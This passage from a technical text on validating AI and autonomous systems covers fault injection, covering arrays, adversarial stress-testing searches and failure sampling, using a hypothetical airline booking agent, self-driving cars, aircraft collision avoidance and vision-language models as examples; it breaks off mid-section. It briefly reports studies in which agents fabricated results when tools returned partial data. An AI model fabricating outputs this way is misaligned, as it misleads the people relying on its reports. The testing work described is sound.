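A case with twelve tool calls, six kinds of fault and three kinds of persistence allows 216 different injections, even without combining faults. Running each injection 29 times, which is usually enough to see a failure that occurs in one run in ten, would take 6,264 runs for this one case and cost $626 at ten cents a run.

Hardware engineers have exact ways to shorten such a list. *BEC* (Ko and Burgstaller, 2024) analyses a program before it runs to find which bit flips are worth testing. An existing method injects a fault into a stored value only when the program is about to read it, because flipping the bit at any moment since the last access has the same effect. *BEC* also skips bits that cannot affect the result, and tests one bit from each group whose corruption has identical effects. In a small example, this reduces injections from 288 to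 225. Across eight programs, it cut injections by 13.7% on average, with no loss of accuracy.

The same reasoning works for an agent, though less exactly. If the agent reads a fare three times, the tester only needs to make the last reading before the charge out of date. There is no point injecting a wrong seat number if the agent never uses it. One test can probably cover several wordings of "service unavailable", but a language model may react differently to different words, so the tester should occasionally try the other wordings.

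Many injections have no effect. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 12.2% of the runs that should have contained a fault had none, either because the agent called no tools or because an intermittent fault never occurred. Without these runs, the score falls by 67% instead of 60%. Kaynar and colleagues found that their partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example because the reply had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the true fabrication rate for partial data would be about 56% instead of 38%. Testers can avoid much of this waste by first reading the log of a run without faults to see which calls the agent makes and what they return.

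A car's software makes so many decisions that choosing the right moment saves far more. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a safety margin:

margin = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

One study looked for faults that would reduce a positive safety margin to zero or less. In one example, another car changed lanes and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. Raising the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused a crash. Simulating all 98,400 candidate faults would have taken 615 days. A statistical model of how faults spread through the car's software picked out 561 in under four hours, and 460 of these proved hazardous.

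Jha and colleagues contrast this with 5,000 random injections over several weeks, which revealed no hazards. This comparison probably overstates their method's advantage. If at least 460 of the 98,400 faults were hazardous, 5,000 random picks from the same list should have included about 23 of them, so the random injections must have been mostly milder faults, such as single flipped bits in a processor. It is also unclear how many hazardous faults the model overlooked. Even so, finding 460 hazards in 561 attempts is an excellent use of a test budget.

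The booking agent's equivalent of a two-metre margin is the moment before it charges a card, changes a booking or tells a passenger that something has happened. A short list of faults for those moments could look like this:

| Place and moment | Faults to inject |
|---|---|
| Last reading of the booking before a charge | An error that clears on retry; a permanent error; an old fare; a reply without the fare conditions |
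| Card charge | The charge succeeds but the tool reports a time-out; the charge fails and the tool reports a time-out |
| Booking change | The change succeeds but the tool reports a time-out; the change fails and the tool reports a time-out; the tool reports success but the booking is unchanged |

Running these nine faults and a clean version of the case 29 times each takes 290 runs and costs $29. The saving depends on the tester correctly identifying what the agent relies on. The tester can check this for another $30 by running 300 injections chosen at random from those left out. If none of them causes a serious failure, then by the 3/n rule the rate of such failures among the omitted injections is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If any of them does, the agent relies on something missing from the list.

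## Covering combinations of conditions with few tests

A test plan needs more than a list of faults to inject, because the agent may react to the same fault differently in different cases. It might recover from a payment time-out when one adult is travelling, but charge twice when a parent travels with a child. Testers call this an interaction failure, which appears only when two or more conditions hold at once. Testing each condition separately cannot reveal it, and there are too many combinations of all the conditions to test every one. Combinatorial testing is a compromise that covers every pair of conditions, or every triple, with as few tests as possible.

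### Factors and values

The tester first describes the possible scenarios as a set of factors, each with a few values. Fare type, for example, might be flexible, standard or non-refundable. A factor such as the time left before departure has thousands of values, so the tester divides it into ranges within which the system should behave the same way. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends taking these ranges from the specification and testing at their boundaries, where programming errors are more likely. If the change fee rises 24 hours before departure, good values to test are exactly 24 hours, one minute more and one minute less. The guide also advises using at most eight to ten values per factor.

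*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) reports that testers of driverless cars sometimes use combinatorial testing to choose a range for each factor, such as a car's speed, and then draw an exact value from that range. They often draw it according to how common each value is on real roads.

### Nine tests for four factors

Four factors with three values each have 3⁴, or 81, combinations. These nine tests cover every pair of values:

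| Test | Fare | Travellers | Time to departure | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flexible | One adult | Over 24 hours | None |
| 2 | Flexible | Two adults | 3–24 hours | Payment time-out |
| 3 | Flexible | Adult and child | Under 3 hours | Old fare |
| 4 | Standard | One adult | 3–24 hours | Old fare |
| 5 | Standard | Two adults | Under 3 hours | None |
| 6 | Standard | Adult and child | Over 24 hours | Payment time-out |
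| 7 | Non-refundable | One adult | Under 3 hours | Payment time-out |
| 8 | Non-refundable | Two adults | Over 24 hours | Old fare |
| 9 | Non-refundable | Adult and child | 3–24 hours | None |

Each pair of values in the travellers and fault columns appears in exactly one test. One adult appears with no fault in test 1, an old fare in test 4 and a time-out in test 7. Two adults appear with the same faults, in the same order, in tests 5, 8 and 2, and an adult and child in tests 9, 3 and 6. The same is true of the other five pairs of columns. Each of the six pairs of columns has nine pairs of values, which makes 54 in total. Each test contains six of these, so nine tests cover all 54 without repeating any.

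A set of tests has t-way coverage if every combination of values of any t factors appears in at least one test. Such a set is a covering array of strength t, so the table is a covering array of strength 2, also called a pairwise array. If some pair of values always causes a failure, at least one of the nine tests will fail. For example, an agent that always charges families twice after a time-out would fail test 6.

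The guarantee does not extend to triples of values. The four factors have 108 triples, and the nine tests cover 36. If the agent charges the customer twice only when a parent and child have a non-refundable ticket and the payment times out, it will pass all nine tests. Covering every triple takes 27 tests.

### How the number of tests grows

If each factor has v values, any t factors have vᵗ combinations of values. Each test contains only one of these combinations, so an array covering all of them needs at least vᵗ tests. Kuhn and colleagues give the array's size as roughly proportional to vᵗ log n for n factors.

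The number of factors matters much less than the other two quantities. The booking agent's original ten conditions, with five values each, have 1,125 pairs of values. A random test contains any given pair with probability 1/25, so N random tests miss an average of 1,125 × (24/25)ᴺ pairs. This average falls below 1 when N reaches 173, so at least one set of 173 tests must miss no pairs, which makes it a pairwise array. For twenty conditions, the same calculation gives 208 tests, although the number of full combinations rises from 9.8 million to about 95 trillion.

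Well-designed arrays are much smaller than random sets. Kuhn and colleagues cover all triples of ten factors with four values each in 151 tests, while random selection needs over 900. They also show how quickly the number grows with t, using nine settings of an Android phone that have 172,800 combinations:

| Combinations covered | Tests | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 29 | 0.02% |
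| Every triple | 137 | 0.08% |
| Every four | 625 | 0.4% |
| Every five | 2,532 | 1.5% |
| Every six | 9,168 | 5.3% |

Factors with only two values need especially few tests. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* by Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) gives an exact formula for covering pairs of on–off factors: N tests are enough for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) factors, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Six tests therefore cover up to ten factors, and eight cover up to 35. For most other arrays, nobody knows the smallest possible size.

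If the two factors with the most values have m and n values, a pairwise array needs at least m × n tests. Merging values of these factors is therefore usually a better way to save tests than dropping a factor with few values.

### Building an array

Testers usually generate the array with a program. A typical greedy generator lists every pair, tries many candidate tests, keeps the one that covers the most uncovered pairs, and repeats until none remain. This is fast but does not always produce the smallest array. *SeqTG* (2026) measured two generators, PICT and Jenny, on random sets of factors and found that the last 10% of pairs took roughly 40% of the tests. It proposes solving a series of smaller optimisation problems instead. A tester with little money could add tests by hand for the most dangerous pairs, then stop once 90% of all pairs are covered.

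Some combinations cannot occur. Suppose a flexible ticket never requires a payment when the passenger changes flights. Test 2, which combines a flexible ticket with a payment time-out, is then impossible. Deleting it would remove the only test of five other pairs, including two adults with a payment time-out. Nine tests are no longer enough, so the tester can change the fault in test 2 to "none" and add a tenth test with a standard ticket, two adults, 3–24 hours and a payment time-out.

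Kuhn and colleagues recommend giving such constraints to the generator so that it can plan around them. In one of their examples, a constraint reduced the array from ten tests to nine. But constraints can make the smallest array much harder to find. Serra and colleagues note that for pairs of on–off factors, constraints turn an easy problem into an NP-hard one, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their faster method often finds the smallest array but does not guarantee it. Testers should exclude only combinations that cannot happen. They should keep requests that the airline's rules forbid, because passengers will make them anyway.

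Testers can also measure the coverage of tests they already have, which is the share of all possible pairs that appear in those tests. The first five tests in the table cover 30 of 54 pairs, or 56%. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source programs and found that coverage of this kind was a valid predictor of how well a set detected faults.

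*WM-Cov* (2026) applies the idea to simulated driving, counting pairs such as an interaction type with a risk level, or a behaviour with a failure mode. Testers don't know the behaviour or failure mode until the run ends, so they can use this measure to find missing pairs but not to build a complete array in advance.

### How many conditions a failure needs

The case for covering only pairs or triples comes from counts of past software failures, which NIST began to study in 1999. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system and counted how many conditions had to hold to trigger each failure. They compared the results with earlier counts for medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 NIST guide added network security software. The table shows the share of failures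 that needed no more than the given number of conditions:

| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA data system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| Up to 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| Up to 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| Up to 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

Pairwise testing could have triggered between 62% and 97% of the failures, depending on the software, and covering every combination of three conditions could have triggered at least 87%. No failure needed a combination of more than six conditions.

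The way people write programs may explain part of the pattern. Branching statements tell a program what to do under certain conditions. Kuhn and colleagues report that among 7,685 of these statements in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. Failures that depend on four conditions will be rare if few branches depend on that many.

The counts probably understate complex failures. Only 109 of 342 medical-device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and a failure that needs five conditions at once is rarer and harder to diagnose. The 2004 paper's argument also applies only to software whose inputs have few distinct values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. An agent that reads free text and rewrites its own procedure meets neither requirement.

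The paper includes one early test of an autonomous system, NASA's Remote Agent, which planned a spacecraft's operations. Testing every pair of input values found over 80% of two types of planning flaw, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and the interface.

### Failures that depend on the input

A learned model has no branching statements written by a programmer, so its failures need not follow the same pattern. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tested this on four vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,500 questions, they altered the picture with five kinds of damage, such as blur, and the wording with five kinds of surface error, such as typing mistakes, each at four strengths. This gave 20 altered pictures, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two per question, and about 2.6 million responses in total.

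One model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes, but failed 155 of them (29%) under at least one combination. Qwen3-VL failed 170 of 658 such questions (26%). In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred or when the question contained a few wrong characters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made. Only about 0.5% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so an average over all tests would not have shown how many questions were affected.

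When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests failed on repetition. Random variation therefore does not explain the result. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only one combination and judged 57 valid. If a fifth of such failures were mistakes, the share of affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL would fall only from 29% to about 27%.

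Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question. Their pairwise arrays had four factors, which were the kind and strength of the picture damage and the kind and strength of the text error. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found:

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise array (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
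| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

Even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer affected questions than testing the strongest changes first.

A pairwise array is certain to reveal a failure only if a pair of values causes it whatever the other conditions are. That guarantee held, but it did not cover these failures. Each array tested each kind of picture damage with each kind of text error at only one of the 16 possible combinations of strengths. The result also depended on the question, which acts as a fifth factor with an unlimited number of values.

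The guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the factors. If picture and wording were two factors with 20 altered versions each, pairwise coverage would require all 400 tests. Treating the kind and strength of each change as separate factors reduces this to 25 tests, but leaves out most combinations of a particular picture with a particular wording.

Testing the strongest changes first probably works better because many effects simply add up. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) studied this using a margin, the model's log-probability for the correct answer minus its log-probability for the wrong one. Suppose the margin is 3 for the original question, 1 with a damaged picture and 1.5 with altered wording. The two changes reduce it by 2 and 1.5, so together they should reduce it to −0.5, and the model gets the answer wrong even though neither change causes a failure alone and the two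 do not interact. Among the joint failures for which *VLTest* had these probabilities, only 16.5% required more than this addition. When effects add up, stronger changes are more likely to reduce the margin below zero, while a pairwise array uses most of its tests on weaker ones.

Testing only the strongest changes misses some failures. Of the questions Qwen2.5-VL passed under all 25 maximum-strength combinations, it failed 14% under at least one other combination. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 11%. One reason is that a stronger text error may change different words than a weaker one, so it can miss the change that causes the failure.

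To find a better order, Wan and Wang counted how often the other three models had failed under each of the 400 combinations, on different pictures, and tested the most frequent failures first. The advantage over testing the strongest changes first was greatest when few tests were run. With ten tests per question, the new order found about 70% of the affected questions, compared with about 30%.

Collecting the other models' results took between 327,000 and 420,000 model calls, while using them to test a new model on 300 questions took 10,000 to 13,000. The method therefore makes most sense when earlier results already exist or when the tester can reuse them for many updates. All four models are small and weaker than today's best, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, although the same kind of gap could still exist.

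### When covering arrays are still useful

Much of the booking agent's behaviour depends on ordinary software, including the fare rules, the tools and the card processor. The old failure counts are more relevant to this software, and a pairwise array takes few tests to check that its parts work together.

The tester can run each row of the array on the language model with many different requests. Using 29 requests per row, which is usually enough to reveal a failure that affects one request in ten, takes 261 runs across the nine rows and costs $26.10. Repeating a single request 29 times per row would cost the same but could miss a failure that depends on the wording. When a test fails, the tester can find out which conditions caused the failure by repeating the test with one condition at a time returned to normal. Duan and colleagues check which changes caused each joint failure by also testing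 the original input and each change alone.

Tests of small combinations can also be used to predict average performance under larger ones. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung et al., 2026) measured the accuracy of image and language models under one or two changes, then trained a statistical model to predict it under three or four. With three changes at five strengths each, the study ran 91 tests and predicted the results of the other 125. The overall error was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer calls to the model under test. The error reached about 11 percentage points in the hardest group, where all three changes were strong. An airline can use these predictions to estimate average accuracy, but not to identify which requests will fail.

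Testers also need to vary the order in which an adaptive agent meets different cases, because each case can change its procedure. Kuhn and colleagues describe a tool that builds sequence covering arrays, which cover orders of events instead of combinations of values. Ten kinds of case have about 3.6 million possible orders, but one sequence and its reverse are enough to put every kind both before and after every other. The tester would start both sequences from the same saved procedure. The two sequences cover only two of the six possible orders of any three kinds of case, so they could still miss a harmful change that occurs only when three cases come in a particular order.

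## Searching automatically for failures

Unlike a covering array, which sets every test in advance, an automatic search uses the result of each test to choose the next. It can therefore run most of its tests in conditions where the system comes close to failing.

Suppose the booking agent must not charge a card on a fare 60 or more minutes old, and the tester controls how long a simulated passenger takes to answer each question. In the first test every answer takes five minutes, and the agent charges on a fare that is 12 minutes old, which leaves a margin of 48 minutes. A longer wait before the first answer leaves the margin unchanged, because the agent has not read the fare yet. A longer wait before the last answer cuts the margin to 20 minutes, so the search keeps lengthening that wait until the agent charges on a fare 61 minutes old. A tester who recorded only passes and failures would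 not have known which wait to lengthen, because the agent passed both of those tests.

### Two search problems

A test can be written as a list of disturbances, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₘ), one for each of the m steps in a run. Let c(x) be a score for the resulting run, such as a robustness score, that falls below zero when the system fails. Falsification is the search for any failure at all:

find x such that c(x) < 0

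The usual method is to minimise c(x) and stop when it drops below zero.

For many systems it is too easy to find some failure. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely failure. If p(x) is the probability of the disturbances in real use, the problem becomes:

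maximise p(x) subject to c(x) < 0

A search can handle both parts in turn, by minimising c(x) until it finds a failure and then maximising p(x) among the failures.

The score helps only if it changes gradually. A fare's age changes gradually, but a second charge either happens or doesn't, so the tester needs a substitute for that failure. For example, runs in which the agent retries a charge without first reading the booking could get a lower score.

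### Evolutionary search and the cross-entropy method

An evolutionary search begins with, say, 50 random tests. It runs and scores them, then picks pairs to combine, favouring tests with low scores. A new test might take its first six disturbances from one parent and its last six from the other. The search then changes a few disturbances at random and repeats the process with the new tests. Twenty rounds would take 1,000 runs, or $100 at ten cents a run. Corso and colleagues note in their survey that such methods are not guaranteed to find the best answer but can work well when there are very many possible inputs.

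Any method that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a test that the system passes but does worse on than all similar tests. Simulated annealing, a related method, sometimes accepts a test on which the system does better. It moves from a test with score c to one with a higher score c′ with probability e^(−β(c′ − c)), so a larger β makes such moves less likely. With β = 1, it accepts a test that scores two points higher about 14% of the time.

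The cross-entropy method adjusts a probability distribution instead of individual tests. Suppose the passenger waits an average of five minutes in the first 100 tests, but 12 minutes in the ten tests with the lowest scores. The method draws the next 100 waits from a distribution centred near 12 minutes, again keeps the lowest-scoring tenth, and repeats this until the tests it keeps are failures. The full version also weights each kept test according to how likely it is in real use.

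The method works poorly when its distribution has the wrong shape. A single bell curve has only one peak, so it fits badly when both very short and very long waits cause failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that, in one driving scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few of the failures on either side and too many of a rare kind in the middle.

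Searching is also harder with language-model agents because their scores vary from run to run. If an agent fails one run in ten whatever the passenger does, a search will keep the tests that happened to fail, as if their details had caused the failures. The tester should rerun the best candidates before trusting them. As with fault injection, each run should start from the same saved procedure.

### Tree search

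A run unfolds step by step, and tree search makes use of this. Each branch of the tree is a disturbance, and a path from the root is the beginning of a test. Monte Carlo tree search, the most common version, repeats four steps:

1. Follow promising branches from the root to the edge of the tree.
2. Add a new disturbance there.
3. Finish the run with random disturbances.
4. Use the result to update the value of every branch on the path.

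At each fork, the search takes the branch with the highest value of

Q + k√(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average reward so far, N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of times the search has tried this branch, and k sets how much to explore. Suppose a fork has had 100 visits and k is 0.5. A time-out, tried 90 times with an average reward of 0.6, gets 0.71. A change of mind by the passenger, tried ten times with an average of 0.4, gets 0.74. The search tries the change of mind, because ten attempts are too few to dismiss it.

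Lee and colleagues had to search for failures in a simulator whose internal state they couldn't access. They searched by choosing the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. Because the same seeds always reproduced the same run, the search could return to any point in the search tree by replaying the seeds that led there.

### Training an adversary

Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a game against the system. An adversary chooses the disturbances and learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that earn more reward. Lee and colleagues give it this reward:

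| Moment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | A fixed bonus, zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is how far the run was from a failure |
| Any earlier step | log p(xₜ given sₜ), the log-probability of the disturbance xₜ in the current state sₜ |

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the total over the earlier steps is the log-probability of the whole sequence. Suppose 1% of the booking agent's tool calls time out and 5% of passengers change their minds. Two time-outs have a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, for a total of about −9.2. A time-out and a change of mind have a probability of 1 in 2,000, for a total of about −7.6. If both sequences make the agent charge twice, the adversary learns to produce the second. The gap between the bonus and the penalty must be large enough that an unlikely failure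 still scores higher than a likely pass.

Lee and colleagues used the method, with tree search as the learning algorithm, on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, and 18 searches ended with the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random sampling with the same computing time found no such cases. With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found one. In some of those, the system told all three aircraft to climb at the same rate, because it coordinated them only in pairs. The developers knew of this flaw and were working on it.

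The same paper describes a version of this search for systems that change. The adversary runs the old and new systems side by side and earns a reward when only the new one fails. In 2,700 encounters, keeping the ten best runs from each, it found 28 runs in which ACAS X had a near-collision and the older system did not. When it searched instead for runs in which only the older system had a near-collision, it found 39. An airline could search this way for requests that a revised procedure handles worse than the previous one.

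### A car and a pedestrian

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an adversary against a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles an hour. At each step the adversary chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. A run without a collision ended with a reward of

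−10,000 − 1,000 × distance between car and pedestrian

An early attempt that left the car and pedestrian 3 metres apart would score −13,000, and one that left them 1 metre apart would score −11,000, so the adversary learned to bring them together. A collision carried no final penalty. Each earlier step added −log(1 + M) to the score, where M measures how far the disturbance was from the model's prediction of a pedestrian walking at a constant speed and a sensor without errors. A step with M = 0 added nothing, and a step with M = 9 added −2.3.

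In one case in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), the pedestrian started 4 metres from the centre of the car's lane, walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second, and would reach it in 2.9 seconds. The car started 35 metres from the crossing and at full speed would arrive in 3.1 seconds. The adversary therefore had to do very little to cause a collision, and the best one it found had a total reward of −1.7. The collision revealed a real flaw in the car, which ignored people until they stepped into the road.

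In another case, the pedestrian started 2 metres from the centre and would have reached it long before the car. The adversary made the pedestrian turn towards the car to cause a collision, and received a reward of −62. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the collision and say it offers no guidance for improving the car.

The adversary, a neural network, took 800,000 simulator steps in each of these cases. If a run lasts 100 steps, that is 8,000 runs, which would cost $800 for the booking agent. Koren and colleagues report that tree search needed over a hundred times as many steps, but their figures show this only for the harder cases. In the 4-metre case, they report 1.85 million steps for tree search, which they calculated by multiplying the average for a single search by 100 to allow for unreliable results. A single search therefore found a collision after about 18,500 steps on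 average, so tree search may be cheaper when failures are easy to reach and one example is enough.

### When a search keeps finding the same failure

Once a search for the highest reward has found a high-reward failure, it can keep returning similar ones, because it gets no extra reward for finding different ones. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, asked for 25 failures in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped.

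They then added a bonus for failures that differed from earlier ones. The program divided each path into the same number of segments, took the average distance between matching segments, and paid more for larger distances. With the same number of search iterations, the results were:

| Kind of failure | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks into the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
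| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The ten new failures are the useful ones because they may point to faults in the driving software. But the tester has to define when two failures count as different. Two failures can involve paths that are far apart on the road and still have the same cause, just as two differently worded requests can lead the booking agent to make the same mistake.

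Varying the starting conditions also helps. *Dynasto* (2026) combined a trained adversary for driving tests with a search over the starting conditions, and found about 22% more groups of similar failures than the adversary alone. An evolutionary search was not significantly better than choosing the conditions at random, which is simpler.

Random tests come closer to automatic search in the variety of failures they find than in the number. In a set of safety tests on GPT-5-Chat, *STELLAR* (2026), an automatic search for failures in applications built on language models, found up to 98% of the groups of failures, more than the other methods. On weaker models, whose failures are easier to trigger, random tests and covering arrays sometimes did about as well.

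### Sampling from all the failures

A more thorough remedy is to stop looking for the best failure and draw failures in proportion to how often they would occur. The target is

p*(x) ∝ p(x) if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise

For small problems, a program can work backwards from the failures. Suppose there is a 1% chance that another car speeds up at some moment, and the chance of a crash is 50% if it does and 0.1% otherwise. The overall chance of a crash is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%, and 83% of that comes from the car speeding up. A sampler that makes the car speed up 83% of the time, and chooses every later disturbance by the same rule, produces crashes in their true proportions.

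In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied this to a car turning left. With one other car, 16.7% of their runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.8% of random runs. Adding cars makes the problem much larger. They described each car by 900 possible states, so two cars have 810,000 combinations and five have about 590 trillion. For five cars, they solved each pair separately and trained a neural network to combine the answers.

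Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, used a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until a realistic example remains, in this case a sequence of disturbances. The training works as follows:

1. Run tests with ordinary random disturbances and score them.
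2. Set a threshold that the lowest-scoring share of the tests, such as half, falls below.
3. Train the model on all the tests so far that score below the threshold, telling it each test's score.
4. Ask the model for new tests with scores between the threshold and outright failure, run them, and return to step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

One of their five problems was a simulated lunar lander with errors in its position and tilt readings, which should miss its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. To learn what the failures looked like, Delecki and colleagues ran two billion random simulations, which took 520 days of computer time, and took 1,000 of the failures as a reference. They then gave each method 100,000 simulations:

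| Method | Generated runs that failed | Reference failures with a generated run close by |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | – |

A tester who looked only at the first column would choose adaptive stress testing, even though it had learned to produce nearly the same failure repeatedly. The diffusion model's advantage would be expensive to get with the booking agent, since 100,000 runs at ten cents each would cost $10,000. Generating the disturbances would also be harder, because here they were lists of numbers, which are much easier to generate than a passenger's messages.

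### A commercial truck

Most of these experiments used simple driving rules that fail easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of a commercial truck's driving software. Torc Robotics, a driverless-truck company, provided funding and three of the co-authors. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane. The disturbance is an error in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position, and the typical error grows with distance.

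| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Collisions in test runs | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | None | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 1,000 | 300 | 9 runs (3%) | −1,491 |

By the 3/n rule, the 2,000 random runs show that random errors cause a collision in less than about 0.15% of runs. The diffusion model therefore produced collisions at least 20 times as often as random testing would.

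The last column shows, surprisingly, that the collisions found by adaptive stress testing needed far less likely errors than the diffusion model's, even though adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure. The comparison is rough, because a longer run also lowers the total, but a gap of almost 1,400 on a logarithmic scale is enormous. The adversary had converged on one pattern that worked and never found the likelier ones. It even shifted the other vehicle's apparent position to the right first, although only a shift to the left was needed to cause the crash.

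Warner and colleagues grouped 300 of the adversary's failures by their position errors to make the collisions useful to engineers. They treated each failure as a list of these errors over time. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, found a few basic patterns that can be added in different amounts to approximate every list. A clustering algorithm then sorted the failures by those amounts into three groups, and the researchers reconstructed a typical error pattern for each group. Replaying these typical patterns caused a collision in every scenario they tried. The basic patterns were strongest just before impact, so engineers know which moments to examine.

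The three groups do not amount to three independent faults, because all the failures came from an adversary that was repeating itself. The first three basic patterns also accounted for only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. Grouping the diffusion model's collisions would reveal more about the truck, but there were only nine, which is too few to group.

The computing for all three methods cost about $69 at the cloud price the researchers quote. That excludes tuning the adversary, which took 4,500 runs (300 for each of 15 combinations of settings), nearly as many as the 4,600 in the main experiment. With two of the four learning rates they tried, only 3% of the training runs ended in a collision, compared with 96% for the other two, so an airline planning such a search should budget for tuning.

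### Unrealistic and unavoidable failures

Engineers can object that an adversary finds failures that would never happen or that no system could prevent. The pedestrian who walks into a stopped car is an example of both. Including probability in the reward partly addresses this objection, but how well it does so depends on the accuracy of the model that supplies the probabilities. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found required a pilot to climb or dive suddenly towards another aircraft. They consider such moves even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots receive an early traffic alert that the simulator left out.

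The model can also make a failure look too unlikely. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different moments are independent. If a sensor is equally likely to err to the left or right, the probability of 20 errors in a row to the left is then about one in a million. But a misaligned sensor makes the same error every time. Steady errors of this kind caused the lunar lander's failures, so a tester should include "the sensor is misaligned" as a single disturbance with its own probability.

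When a search finds failures that the system could not have avoided, the tester needs a narrower definition of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had spent more than a chosen share of the run breaking formal rules about safe distances and braking. In most of the collisions this search found, the car had broken the rules for over a quarter of the time. For the booking agent, the tester could exclude cases in which no tool could have shown the agent the truth.

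Another option is to sort failures afterwards. Warner and colleagues classed four of the diffusion model's nine collisions as unavoidable, because stopping in time would have required harder braking than the truck can manage, and blamed the driving software for the other five. In those four, however, the required braking did not exceed the truck's limit until 0.23 seconds before impact, on average, so braking a few seconds earlier might have prevented the crash.

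### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters they searched. They say it is uncertain whether none was possible or the search missed one. The 3/n rule can't settle this because a search, by design, doesn't sample situations in the proportions that occur in use.

Finding the most likely failure does not put an upper limit on the overall failure rate either. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer note that every other failure is at most as likely, but there may be many others. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million per run and a thousand others are each half as likely, the system fails about once in 2,000 runs. The comparison also holds only if the search found the most likely failure, which the adversary in the truck study did not.

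The survey by Corso and colleagues describes coverage measures that compare each region's share of the tests with its share of the space of possible disturbances. These measures can reveal regions that the search never visited, but a region with many tests may still contain an undiscovered failure.

Mutation testing checks the search more directly, by planting known faults in the system and counting how many the search finds. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted faults but none in the real system, that is fairly good evidence that the system has no faults of that kind. If it finds only five of the 20, finding none in the real system is weak evidence. Either way, it makes sense to keep part of the budget for random tests, because random tests that find no failures put an upper limit on the failure rate, and a search that finds none does not.

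## Using cheaper models and simulators to choose tests

The searches of the truck's software took 4,600 runs at about 1.5 cents each. Few testers could afford that many tests on a track, where each one needs a vehicle and a crew. Testers can use cheap predictions to decide which expensive tests are worth running. These predictions come from surrogate models, which are statistical models fitted to past tests, or from running the test on a proxy system, which is a cheaper stand-in. A proxy could be a simulator, or a smaller language model in place of the booking agent's usual one.

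### Choosing a sixth test from five

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a car park while a car reverses out of a space. The tester varies when the car starts to move. The score is the smallest gap between the two in metres, minus the 1 metre required, so a negative score is a failure. Five tests give these results:

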